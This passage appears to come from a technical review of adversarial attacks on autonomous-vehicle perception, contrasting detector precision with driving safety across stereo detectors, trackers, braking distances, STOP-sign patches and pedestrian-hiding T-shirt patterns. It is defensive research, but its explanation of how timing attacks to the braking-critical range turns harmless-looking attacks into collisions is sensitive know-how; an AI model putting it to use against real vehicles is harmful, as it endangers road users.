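| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Stereo R-CNN, strongest perturbation | 5.4 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| Stereo R-CNN, targeted patch | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DSGN, no attack | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| DSGN, strongest perturbation | 3.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| DSGN, targeted patch | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The ranking of the two attacks reverses when safety is measured by safe driving rate instead of collisions. Over all 1,800 attempts with Stereo R-CNN, about 40 collisions occurred without an attack, 45 under the targeted patch and 107 under the strongest perturbation. The average safe driving rate was lower under the patch (69%) than under the perturbation (80%), because the planner failed to find a path about 506 times under the patch and 254 under the perturbation.

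DSGN also looks less immune to the perturbation when collisions are counted separately. They rose from about 24 to 56 in 1,800 attempts. The safe driving rate barely reflects this rise because 32 extra collisions are few compared with the roughly 177 times DSGN's planner failed to find a path even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the rise in DSGN's collision rate for changes to the right lane, from 1.7% to 3.6%, as an example of how little the driving results changed. That rise is small in absolute terms, but the collision rate more than doubled.

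Collisions also increased steadily with the strength of the perturbation. The effect is clearest for changes to the right lane:

| Collisions per 100 scenarios, right lane (calculated) | No attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, weaker attack | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| DSGN, stronger attack | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Stereo R-CNN, weaker attack | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
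| Stereo R-CNN, stronger attack | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

DSGN lost more than two-thirds of its AP in the first step of the weaker attack, when collisions had hardly changed. By the third step, AP was close to zero and collisions had doubled. AP and safety both fell under the perturbation, but AP fell first. "Decoupled" is right in the sense that nobody could have predicted the number of collisions from the loss of AP, but it is too strong if it means that the two are unrelated.

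The patch results for lane keeping support this narrower claim even when only collisions are counted. With Stereo R-CNN, the strongest perturbation lowered precision far more than the patch did, but it caused 3.2 collisions per 100 scenarios compared with the patch's 2.7, a difference of about three collisions in 600 scenarios.

It is unclear whether the failed plans should count as unsafe. Zhang's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, defines driving safety as the ability to move without endangering or harming passengers, the vehicle or anything around it. A collision clearly violates that definition, but a planner that finds no path has not harmed anyone yet.

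CommonRoad's rules make the problem worse. Irani Liu and Althoff require a valid solution to reach the goal, which in this experiment was 15 metres ahead. If a ghost blocks the lane 10 metres ahead, a driver who thought it was real would stop, but the planner gets no credit for stopping because the vehicle has not reached the goal. In a real vehicle, many of the failed plans might have been unnecessary stops and others might have been dangerous, but the experiment provides no way to distinguish them.

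Assuming that every failed plan was harmless gives a lower bound on the harm, and assuming that every one was dangerous gives an upper bound. With Stereo R-CNN and the vehicle keeping its lane, the targeted patch made between 2.7% and 45.3% of scenarios unsafe, and the strongest perturbation made between 3.2% and 12.6% unsafe. The patch was therefore worse if more than about 2% of the failed plans would have been dangerous. For changes to the left lane, the patch was not worse at any share, because it caused fewer collisions and only slightly more failed plans than the perturbation.

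### What did the vehicle collide with?

All of these counts depend on which objects the collision check included. Zhang and colleagues write that the evaluation software inserts the planned path into the planning scenario, which they build from the detected objects, and looks for collisions there. If this description is literally accurate, the check would count a collision with an object that wasn't there and overlook one with a real car that the detector had missed. The thesis describes the step in the same words.

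The results suggest that the check used the true objects. According to Irani Liu and Althoff, a valid CommonRoad solution does not collide with any obstacle in its scenario. If the planner followed this rule and the check used the same obstacles as the planner, there would be no collisions, but the published rates range from 0.7% to 11.3%. With DSGN, collisions also increased under the perturbation while the success rate stayed the same, as expected if the planner found paths as easily as before but had the wrong positions for some real cars.

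The inference isn't certain, because Zhang and colleagues count a plan as successful even if its path includes a collision, so their planner may sometimes have returned a path through a detected obstacle. In that case, some of the recorded collisions were with falsely detected objects that weren't there, and the collision figures overstate the danger of the perturbation attack.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

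The experiment evaluates each frame separately. It has no tracker, and the planner receives no new images during the manoeuvre, so a ghost that appears in one frame blocks the road throughout, and a real car that the detector misses stays missing. On the road, the planner would receive new images many times during those one or two seconds and might discard the ghost or find the missing car. An attacker would also have to keep the deception going from frame to frame. Single-frame tests can therefore exaggerate the danger of both attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested earlier object-hiding attacks in a closed loop, none caused a collision or a traffic violation.

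In other respects the test is too lenient. Starting speeds are random and the planner never receives a measured speed, so a detector can't cause a crash by misjudging how fast another car is going. The 15-metre goal also leaves out most of the road. A car 40 metres ahead counts towards AP but will rarely matter to a manoeuvre that ends after two seconds.

The experiment lacks a control in which the planner receives no objects. After three steps of the weaker attack, DSGN's AP was close to zero, but the safe driving rate for keeping the lane was 95.8%, only 2.2 points below the rate with perfect boxes. The attacked boxes may still have been accurate enough for safe driving. Or most scenarios may have had nothing to hit within 15 metres, so that even a planner given no objects would have scored above 90%. The first explanation would be a real finding about AP, while the second would mean that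 the test was too easy to reveal much about any detector.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of planner mattered by comparing A* with greedy best-first search, which chooses each step only by the estimated distance to the goal. The greedy planner's safe driving rates were 87.9%, 98.0% and 82.3%, at most 2.9 points below those of A*. They concluded that the differences between detectors under attack had nothing to do with the planning algorithm. But both planners were given the true objects, so the comparison shows only that they perform about equally well with correct information. It doesn't show whether they would react in the same way to a falsely detected object in the lane.

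The planner also has limits. According to Irani Liu and Althoff's guide, the built-in planners solve roughly 320 of the 500 CommonRoad scenarios it sets for students. Those scenarios differ from the KITTI ones and are probably harder, but a planner that fails on about a third of them without any attack is a weak basis for treating every failed plan as a danger. A better planner might have found a way around some of the ghosts.

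The classifiers add some uncertainty too, because their accuracy is reported only for ordinary scenes, not attacked ones. It is unclear how often the first network labels a ghost as moving. A ghost with that label gets its own speed and may move out of the vehicle's path or into it.

With 600 scenarios, small differences could be due to chance. For an event that happens in about 3% of scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.3 percentage points. The drop in DSGN's safe driving rate from 83.0% to 79.7% could be chance if the two figures came from separate samples. The rise in its collisions for the same manoeuvre, from 1.4 to 5.0 per 100 scenarios, is too large to be chance, as is the gap between the perturbation and the patch for Stereo R-CNN's lane changes. The attacks ran on the same scenarios, which makes comparisons more precise than these margins suggest, but calculating how much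 more precise requires the result of each scenario.

Even the number 600 is approximate. The tables give a success rate of 84.4%, but 506 successes out of 600 would be 84.3% and 507 would be 84.5%, so either some scenarios dropped out or the figures are averages over several runs. One safe driving rate is also wrong. For DSGN keeping its lane under three steps of the stronger attack, the table lists a success rate of 96.5%, a collision rate of 1.3% and a safe driving rate of 92.9%, but the formula gives a safe driving rate of about 95.2%. Zhang's thesis repeats the error, which makes DSGN look slightly worse than it was at that setting but does not affect any of the main conclusions.

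The first weak attack step alone lowered DSGN's AP by 49 points, but it may not be an attack anyone could carry out on stored images. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, its change of 0.4 units is smaller than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, so rounding the attacked image to whole numbers would undo it. This doesn't affect the comparison between AP and driving, since both used the same altered input.

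### Tests on newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer detector and reported AP and collisions for both kinds of attack. In the nearest equivalent, *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked UniAD, a network that tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans a path from camera images. They tested three attacks on nuScenes recordings. The first added the same noise pattern to every image, the second computed a new pattern for each image, and the third also disturbed the signals that pass between the network's parts. The first two changed each pixel by at most 8 units.

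| Attack on UniAD | Tracking score (AMOTA) | Recall | Error of planned path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 44.9% | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Same noise for all images | 0.231 | 9.5% | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| New noise for each image | 0.008 | 5.1% | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise inside the network too | 0.000 | 5.1% | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

AMOTA is a standard tracking score that penalises missed objects, false detections and confusing one object with another. The planning error is the average distance from the path the recorded vehicle took. The pattern resembles DSGN's. Under the first attack, recall fell by almost four-fifths, but the collision rate rose by only 0.13 points. The second attack lowered recall by only 4.4 points more but caused five times as many collisions as the first. Under the third, recall was the same as under the second, but collisions nearly doubled.

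The first step looks less dramatic when measured by AMOTA, which fell by only 37%, so how much perception and driving seem to diverge depends partly on the perception score used. The ranking of the attacks holds under either score, and the attack that lowered AMOTA most also caused the most collisions. The study has no patch attack and no detection AP, and it is open-loop like the 2021 experiment, so it can support only the half of the claim that concerns perturbations.

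*RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark that applied six attacks to two networks of this type, also found that the attacks degraded perception most. But small perturbations also caused large planning failures, which is evidence against the idea that perturbations are mostly harmless to driving.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) separately supports the claim that a small loss of precision can be dangerous. The study alters the list of objects that reaches the planner, not the images. Its algorithm searches for lists that still score very well on measures such as the nuScenes Detection Score but make the planner fail. It found them for two planners in a range of urban and highway scenarios, without using information about the planners' internal workings. The set-up included a simple tracker, though a lenient one that accepted an object after a single sighting.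 High perception scores therefore do not guarantee a safe plan. The study did not test whether an attacker could produce those particular errors by changing pixels or printing a patch.

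## Why can precision and safety move apart?

Average precision (AP) depends on how many of a detector's boxes match real objects and how the detector ranks those boxes by confidence. The planner's path depends only on whether something appears to be in the way. An attack can therefore cause hundreds of errors that greatly reduce AP without making the road ahead appear blocked. It can also make the lane appear blocked with a single error that hardly changes AP.

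### Where the errors are

A ghost object lowers AP by the same amount wherever it appears. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports a ghost directly in front of the ego vehicle gets about the same mAP as one that always reports a ghost 30 metres behind it. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's path from the map and the surrounding objects, then inserted a one-metre-square ghost at each point of a grid. The prediction changed most when the ghost lay on the vehicle's most likely path.

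Position matters for missed objects too. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed roughly the same whichever five they chose, but the ego vehicle's predicted movement changed more if the missing vehicles were close or fast. Their network imitates recorded driving, so these results show that the ego vehicle would drive differently, not that it would crash. A ghost vehicle can do harm without a crash. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), one close in front makes a slow-moving automated vehicle brake hard.

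Even without an attack, most of a detector's errors occur where they hardly matter. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) examined three systems on nuScenes, two using LiDAR and one combining LiDAR with cameras. They estimated that braking for a ghost would slow the ego vehicle by less than 1 metre per second for 76% to 93% of ghosts, depending on the system and the type of vehicle.

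That estimate still exaggerates the danger because it includes objects in other lanes and even off the road. About 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking were not in the ego vehicle's path, and these were typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, left only about 1% of the ghosts and 2% of the missed objects as possible collisions. Kaul and colleagues warn that this check can exclude collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause.

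Zhang and colleagues explain their 2021 results in the same way. Under the perturbation attack, both detectors reported many ghosts, almost all beside the road. These ghosts lower AP, but the best path rarely runs through the roadside, so the planner chooses the same path as before. A patch produces only a few ghosts, inside the patch itself, but they can easily end up on the road. The formulas for the two attacks fit this account, because nothing in the perturbation attack steers the errors into the lane, whereas the attacker chooses where a patch's ghost will be.

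The best evidence that position matters comes from the randomly placed patches. They made driving with Stereo R-CNN less safe only when they happened to be on the side that the vehicle planned to use, even though the detector and the patch were the same in both cases. AP can't reflect this difference, because a given image with a given patch produces the same boxes whichever lane the vehicle plans to use.

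Zhang and colleagues suspected that perturbations put ghosts beside the road because the roadside is more varied, while the road surface is too uniform for small pixel changes to turn it into something like a car. They tested this by replacing the roadside's texture with the road's in scenes with roadside ghosts. They show one scene for each detector in which the ghosts disappeared, but they don't report how many scenes they tried or how often this happened.

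Even in those two scenes, texture is not the only possible explanation. It is unclear from the description whether the road texture was added before the attack was computed or pasted over the attacked image. Pasting it over the attacked image would also have erased the perturbation from the roadside, which might have removed the ghosts regardless of the new texture.

Most ghosts might also appear off the road simply because the road covers little of the area the detector searches. If a detector searches a strip 60 metres wide, a 3.5-metre lane covers about 6% of it, so nearly all ghosts scattered at random would miss the lane. Counting the ghosts by position over all 600 scenarios would show whether fewer appear on the road than its share of the area would predict. Roadside ghosts leave the vehicle's path free whatever their cause, so the doubts about texture do not weaken the explanation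 for the planner's results.

The planner kept finding paths under the perturbation attack because the false detections were at the roadside, but they don't explain why collisions rose as the attack got stronger. The attack also made the boxes around real objects drift, so the planner may have misjudged where the real cars were.

### How a small shift can bring AP to zero

If a predicted box has exactly the right size for a car 4 metres long but sits d metres too far forward or back, then

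IoU = (4 − d) / (4 + d)

The box therefore fails KITTI's limit of 0.7 once d exceeds about 0.71 metres. If an attack shifts every car's box by 0.8 metres, the IoU is 3.2 / 4.8 = 0.67 and every box fails. AP drops from 100% to zero, although the detector has found every car.

The effect on driving depends on the planner's safety margin. If the planner keeps its path at least 1 metre from every box, a shift of 0.8 metres still leaves at least 0.2 metres between the path and the real cars, so the vehicle won't hit them if they are stationary. The planner may well choose the same path as before. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda et al., 2025) assumes a margin of 0.5 metres, which is too small to guarantee that a 0.8-metre shift won't cause a collision.

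Once every box has failed, AP can't fall any further, so a shift of 3 metres gives the same AP as a shift of 0.8 metres. But the larger shift is much more likely to hide that a car is in the way. This could explain why DSGN lost most of its AP at the first step of the perturbation attack, while collisions rose mainly at later steps. The first step may have pushed many boxes just past the limit, and the later steps may have pushed them further. Zhang and colleagues call the drift slight but don't report any distances, so this explanation remains untested.

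Camera-based detectors are especially sensitive to the matching rule because they often misjudge depth. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) introduced a more tolerant version of AP and tested it on recordings from Waymo. This metric slides each predicted box along the camera's line of sight to correct its depth before computing the overlap, as long as the error is within a set percentage of the object's distance. With a 10% tolerance, AP for a version of the camera-based detector BEVFormer rose from 50.7% to 82.9% for vehicles and from 22.3% to 71.1% for pedestrians. For PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, vehicle AP rose only from 78.6% to 80.7%.

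About two-thirds of the gap between BEVFormer's vehicle AP and a perfect score therefore came from vehicles that it detected but placed at the wrong depth. An attack that slightly increases such a detector's depth error can greatly lower its AP without making it miss any vehicles. But a box that passes the tolerant test may still be unsafe, because a 10% tolerance at 40 metres allows an error of 4 metres, the length of a small car.

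Matching by distance instead of overlap has the same problem with a different cutoff. Kaul and colleagues match boxes within 2 metres and note that an object detected 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed, even though a real planner might tolerate the error.

### How one ghost per scene can block every lane

A single ghost is enough to block a lane, but it lowers AP only slightly when there are many correct boxes. Suppose a detector finds all 40 cars in ten scenes of four cars each and reports nothing else, so its AP is 1. An attack then adds one ghost in the ego lane of every scene.

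If the ten ghosts have lower confidence than all 40 real cars, the detector reaches full recall before any ghost appears on the ranked list, and AP stays at 1. If the ghosts have the highest confidence, they come first on the list, and precision rises to 40/50 = 0.8 once all 40 cars are included. For each recall level, KITTI's method uses the best precision at that level or any higher one, so precision counts as 0.8 across the whole curve, and AP is 0.8.

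Adding ten ghosts beside the road in each scene has the opposite effect. If the ghosts have the highest confidence scores, precision never exceeds 40/140 = 0.29, but every lane stays open.

| Ghosts added to the ten scenes | AP | Ego lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| One per scene, in the lane, lowest confidence | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| One per scene, in the lane, highest confidence | 0.80 | 10 of 10 |
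| Ten per scene, beside the road, highest confidence | 0.29 | 0 of 10 |

The second row applies only if the ghosts' confidence is still above the vehicle's cut-off, because otherwise they don't reach the planner. Autoware's cut-off is 0.2, so if the detector is confident about the real cars, ghosts can score well below them and still pass.

With the vehicle keeping its lane, the targeted patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's AP on easy objects by about 15% of its original value, similar to the 20% drop in the third row. No planner could find a path along the ego lane in any scene of the example, but the planner in the experiment still found one in more than half of the scenarios, presumably because the patch did not always produce a ghost or the ghost did not always block the way.

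### Errors that AP treats as equal

Placing a detected car too far away is usually more dangerous than placing it too near by the same distance. Suppose the ego vehicle plans to stop 2 metres behind a stationary car. If the detector places the car 3 metres too far away, the planned stopping point is 1 metre inside the real car. If it places the car 3 metres too near, the vehicle stops 5 metres behind the real car. If the car is 4 metres long, both errors give an IoU of 1/7.

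*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) treats overestimating an object's distance as a grave safety concern, because following distances and stopping times are calculated from that estimate. It treats underestimating the distance mainly as a loss of performance. *USC* (2022) accordingly requires a predicted box to cover the object and be no farther away than the object is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two misplaced boxes for the same truck. They have the same IoU and position error, but the more distant box makes a collision more likely.

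Tanaka and colleagues measured the difference in a closed loop. They moved some of the true boxes by 0.6 metres in nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for testing planners, and let a planner drive with the altered boxes. They matched boxes by the distance between centres and scored the driving on nuPlan's scale, where higher is better.

| Boxes moved by 0.6 m | mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.928 |
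| Objects within 20 m, moved nearer | 83.2 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, moved farther away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved nearer | 77.3 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved farther away | 77.3 | 0.925 |

For objects within 20 metres, moving them in either direction gave almost the same mAP, but the driving scores were very different. Moving distant objects lowered mAP more than moving close ones did, yet it hardly affected the driving score. Tanaka and colleagues give no margins of error, so changes of less than 0.01, including the small improvement when close objects moved nearer, may be due to chance. The drop to 0.858 is about nine times as large as that improvement.

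The experiment applied the same error to every affected object, which a real attack is unlikely to do. A perturbation could push some cars nearer and others farther away, and AP would not show this. Zhang and colleagues don't report which way their boxes drifted, although that information would help explain the extra collisions.

Heading errors can have no effect on AP. When Tanaka and colleagues rotated the boxes but left their centres in place, mAP stayed at 100, but the driving score fell from 0.928 to 0.854 with a 7.5-degree rotation and to 0.654 with a 45-degree rotation. Rotating the box of a 12-metre bus by 7.5 degrees moves its ends about 0.8 metres sideways, which can put a corner in the next lane. Measuring overlap, as KITTI does, would penalise a large rotation, but it would not show whether the rotated box was in the ego vehicle's way.

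### Why did DSGN resist the patches better?

None of this explains why similar patches, with similar effects on AP, disrupted driving with Stereo R-CNN but not with DSGN. Zhang and colleagues attribute DSGN's resistance to its spatial pyramid pooling, after which the change a patch caused inside the network shrank back to the size of the patch. In Stereo R-CNN, the change kept spreading.

The timing fits their explanation but doesn't show that the pooling caused the shrinkage. DSGN merges the pooling output with features from earlier layers, where the change was still confined to the patch, and this merging may have caused the shrinkage instead. The change had also spread less in DSGN before it reached the pooling, so the pooling can't explain all of the difference between the detectors.

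The harm a disturbance does also doesn't depend only on how far it spreads. Zhang and colleagues found that the patch creates ghosts inside its own area and has little influence on other objects. If so, driving safety depends on whether the detector reports a ghost at the patch, which a disturbance confined to the patch could still cause.

DSGN and Stereo R-CNN also differ in how they get depth from the two images. Chen and colleagues found that DSGN's clean AP was 54.3% when it compared the images at evenly spaced depths and 45.9% when it compared them at evenly spaced disparities. The experiment did not involve attacks, but it shows how much the detector's results depend on components other than the pooling.

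The patches used in the driving tests may also have differed in strength. Zhang and colleagues trained one patch for each detector, using the same step size and number of passes through the data. This does not guarantee equally effective patches, so DSGN's patch may have been further from the best possible one.

They cite *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) for support. It tested patches on networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Networks with a spatial pyramid resisted the patches, while FlowNet and FlowNet2, which have a different structure, made large errors even far from the patch. But the pyramids in that study process the image at several resolutions, which differs from pooling features inside a network.

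A later paper, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021), also rejected the idea that FlowNet was vulnerable because it lacked a pyramid. It compared two versions of FlowNet that both lack one. At its worst position, a patch covering about 2% of the image raised FlowNetC's average error from 11.5 to 52.7 pixels, but FlowNetS's only from 14.3 to 17.4. The main difference between the two networks is that FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares small areas of the two frames to find matching features.

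Schrodi and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They ran FlowNetC with the adversarial patch, but replaced one component's output with what it had produced for a harmless patch of random noise. Replacing the correlation layer's output reduced the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, whereas replacing the output of a branch that bypasses the layer did not reduce it. They also redesigned the network so that each feature entering the correlation layer drew on an area 103 pixels across instead of 31. At the worst position, a striped patch raised the original network's error to 46.1 pixels, but the redesigned network's to only 13.1. They had also improved the training method, so the redesign may not explain the whole difference, but the replacement test involved no retraining.

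Pyramid pooling can even make a network more vulnerable. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) compared PSPNet, which uses pyramid pooling, with FCN, a simpler network with the same underlying image network. Both assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. A patch covering 9% of the image changed the class of 83% of the pixels with PSPNet and 18% with FCN. When the attack disturbed only areas at least 100 pixels from any vehicle or pedestrian, up to 60% of the targeted pixels took the class the attacker wanted with PSPNet, but at most 2% did with FCN. Pooling over large regions gives a network more context, but it also lets a disturbance in one place affect the output in another.

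This means that pyramid pooling is not a general defence against patches, but it is not direct evidence about DSGN, which has a different task and merges its pooled features differently. The patches in the 2021 experiment were also much smaller, at most about 1% of the image, and with a patch of that size Nakka and Salzmann found almost no difference between PSPNet (3% of pixels changed) and FCN (2%). A replacement test like the one on FlowNetC could show what the pooling does in DSGN. The explanation would be wrong if feeding clean pooled features into an attacked DSGN made no difference but feeding in clean features from another component did.

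## What happens to a wrong detection once the whole vehicle responds?

A wrong detection affects driving only if it lasts long enough to get past the tracker and happens at a distance where the vehicle has to act. In closed-loop tests with STOP signs, an attack with a 71% success rate against the detector never made the vehicle pass the stop line. Attacks recomputed to account for braking distance succeeded in most runs. The 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues couldn't show the effect of either duration or distance, because its planner received only one frame.

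### How long an error has to last

A tracker typically starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. Wang and colleagues use H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware.AI (an early version of Autoware), and H = 4 and R = 40 for a tracker from a research paper. To make the vehicle lose a car it is already tracking, an attack must cause at least R misses in a row, which ranges from 5 to 40 for these trackers.

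If the misses are independent, the chance of R misses in a row is the miss rate raised to the power R:

| Miss rate per frame | Six misses in a row | Forty misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | about 1 in 750 million |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

A detector can therefore miss a car in most frames and still detect it often enough for the tracker to keep following it. The table covers one particular run of frames, and a run of misses is more likely to occur somewhere in a longer approach. With a 60% miss rate, the chance of at least six misses in a row somewhere in 15 frames is about 21%.

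Hiding an object is easier if the tracker hasn't found it yet. If the tracker needs detections in four consecutive frames (H = 4) and the detector misses the object 60% of the time, the chance that any given four frames all contain a detection is 0.4⁴, or about 3%. The rule that keeps brief false detections off the list of objects also delays the response to a real object that the detector finds only intermittently.

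The same rule makes ghosts harder to create. The road posters of Wang, He and colleagues created ghosts on BEVDet with a success rate of 62.6% at best, and 23.4% without refinement for each frame. If frames were independent, the posters would create four ghosts in a row 15% of the time at the higher rate and 0.3% of the time at the lower one. The posters lay 7 to 10 metres from the vehicle. A vehicle at 30 mph crosses that 3-metre range in about 0.2 seconds, or four to five frames at 20 frames per second.

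The lenient tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* starts tracking an object after one detection and deletes it only after one second without another detection. A false object that appears in a single frame could therefore remain an obstacle for the planner for that whole second.

In practice, detection errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. A printed pattern looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. Long runs of misses are therefore more common than the table suggests, but they tend to occur at particular distances, and only some distances matter for safety.

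### Where a miss matters

A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops within

braking distance = v² / 2a

A vehicle braking from 30 mph (13.4 m/s) travels 15 metres before it stops if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², and 26 metres if it brakes more gently at 3.4 m/s². From 35 mph, the distances are 20 and 36 metres. Any delay before the brakes act adds to these distances.

To make the vehicle stop too late, an attack has to ensure that the tracker isn't following the object when the vehicle reaches the braking distance. If the tracker has already found the object, the misses must begin R frames earlier. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the vehicle travels 4 metres in six frames and 27 metres in forty, so the detector has to miss the object throughout these ranges:

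| Braking at 30 mph | Braking distance | Misses needed if R = 6 | Misses needed if R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | from 19 m to 15 m | from 42 m to 15 m |
| 3.4 m/s² | 26 m | from 30 m to 26 m | from 53 m to 26 m |

By the time an object is closer than the braking distance, the vehicle has either started braking in time or can no longer stop before reaching it. A miss at that range therefore can't cause a collision unless the vehicle stops braking when the tracker drops the object, but it can make a collision worse. A vehicle travelling at 30 mph that first detects a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and brakes at 6 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph. Counting collisions doesn't distinguish this from hitting the pedestrian at 30 mph without braking.

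These stopping distances affect how to interpret some of the published success rates. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² can stop within 6.5 metres, the distance for which Cui and colleagues designed their traffic cone, only if it is travelling at less than about 20 mph. A faster vehicle has to detect the cone from farther away, where the attack was much weaker.

### STOP signs that the vehicle never missed

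In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often four detectors missed printed STOP signs carrying published attack patterns. They filmed the signs with a phone on a real road, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and ran the detectors on the video. All four were 2D detectors, which outline objects in the image but don't estimate their depth. In a driving simulator, the researchers then randomly removed the sign from the detector's output at the rate measured for each distance. A tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers drove the vehicle towards the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

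The five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45% against the detector alone, and the best reached 71.2%. None caused a violation in any setting where the vehicle stopped for an unaltered sign. In each case the tracker had found the sign before the vehicle reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack had an overall success rate of 53.1% against YOLOv3, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

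The 71.2% also overstates what the attack did to the detector. It is the average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, missed even an unaltered sign in most of them:

| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
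| Average of the nine ranges (calculated) | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The attack pattern added only about 5 percentage points to the miss rate, and all the increase came within 10 metres, roughly the distance the vehicle needs to stop from 25 mph. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. YOLOv2 detected signs at such short range that at 30 and 35 mph the vehicle sometimes passed the stop line even when the sign was unaltered, so its results at those speeds can't be used to judge the attack.

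### The same attacks, aimed at the right distance

Wang and colleagues then recomputed three of the attacks for what they call the system-critical range. This range runs from the minimum braking distance to roughly the farthest point at which the detector can find an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Success rate, all distances | Success rate, critical range | Violations at 25 mph | at 30 mph | at 35 mph |
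|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% | not counted | not counted |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, but the overall attack success rate rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. The recomputed attack on YOLOv5 had a lower overall success rate (62.3%) than the original attack on YOLOv2 (71.2%), yet it caused violations in most runs at 30 and 35 mph, while the YOLOv2 attack caused none. A success rate averaged over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of how the vehicle will drive, even when everyone measures it the same way.

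Speed made a large difference. At 35 mph, the vehicle had to start braking about 20 metres from the line, and the attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in at least 93% of frames at greater distances. At 25 mph, the vehicle could wait until about 10 metres. Between 10 and 15 metres the attack worked in only 4% of frames, so the tracker found the sign in time and no violation occurred. The 10% in the table comes from a version that the researchers adjusted further.

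Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the braking rate for YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The original attack caused no violations with any of the three trackers when the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s². When it could brake at only 3.4 m/s², the violation rate was 20% with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. The recomputed attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs in every combination, even with the tracker that drops an object only after forty misses. The tracker had probably never started tracking the sign, so the number of misses it allowed made no difference.

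Some of the violations under gentle braking might have happened without an attack. Stopping from 35 mph at 3.4 m/s² takes 36 metres, and YOLOv5 found an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Wang and colleagues don't report a control showing how often the vehicle failed to stop for an unaltered sign at these settings.

The simulation also treated misses within each distance range as independent. If real misses come in clusters, the original attacks might sometimes break a track that the simulated ones could not. With only ten runs per speed, zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

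*Adv3D: Generating Safety-Critical 3D Objects through Closed-Loop Simulation* (2023), a different study from the *Adv3D* of Li, Lian and Chen, supports the general point. It searched for vehicle shapes that make an automated vehicle drive badly. When the automated vehicle could react, shapes found using recorded data did less harm than shapes found in closed-loop simulation.

### Pedestrians fared worse

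The reassuring result for existing attacks applies only to STOP signs. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from 2D detectors. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Recomputing the pattern for the critical range raised the collision rate to about 82%.

| Collisions with the original pattern | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
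| YOLOv3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The T-shirt did more harm than the sign patterns because it worked better at the distances that matter. Between 15 and 20 metres, it hid the pedestrian from YOLOv5 in 37% of frames, while the original STOP-sign attack on the same detector worked in 0.3%. Between 20 and 25 metres, the T-shirt worked in 37% of frames and the STOP-sign attack in 12%.

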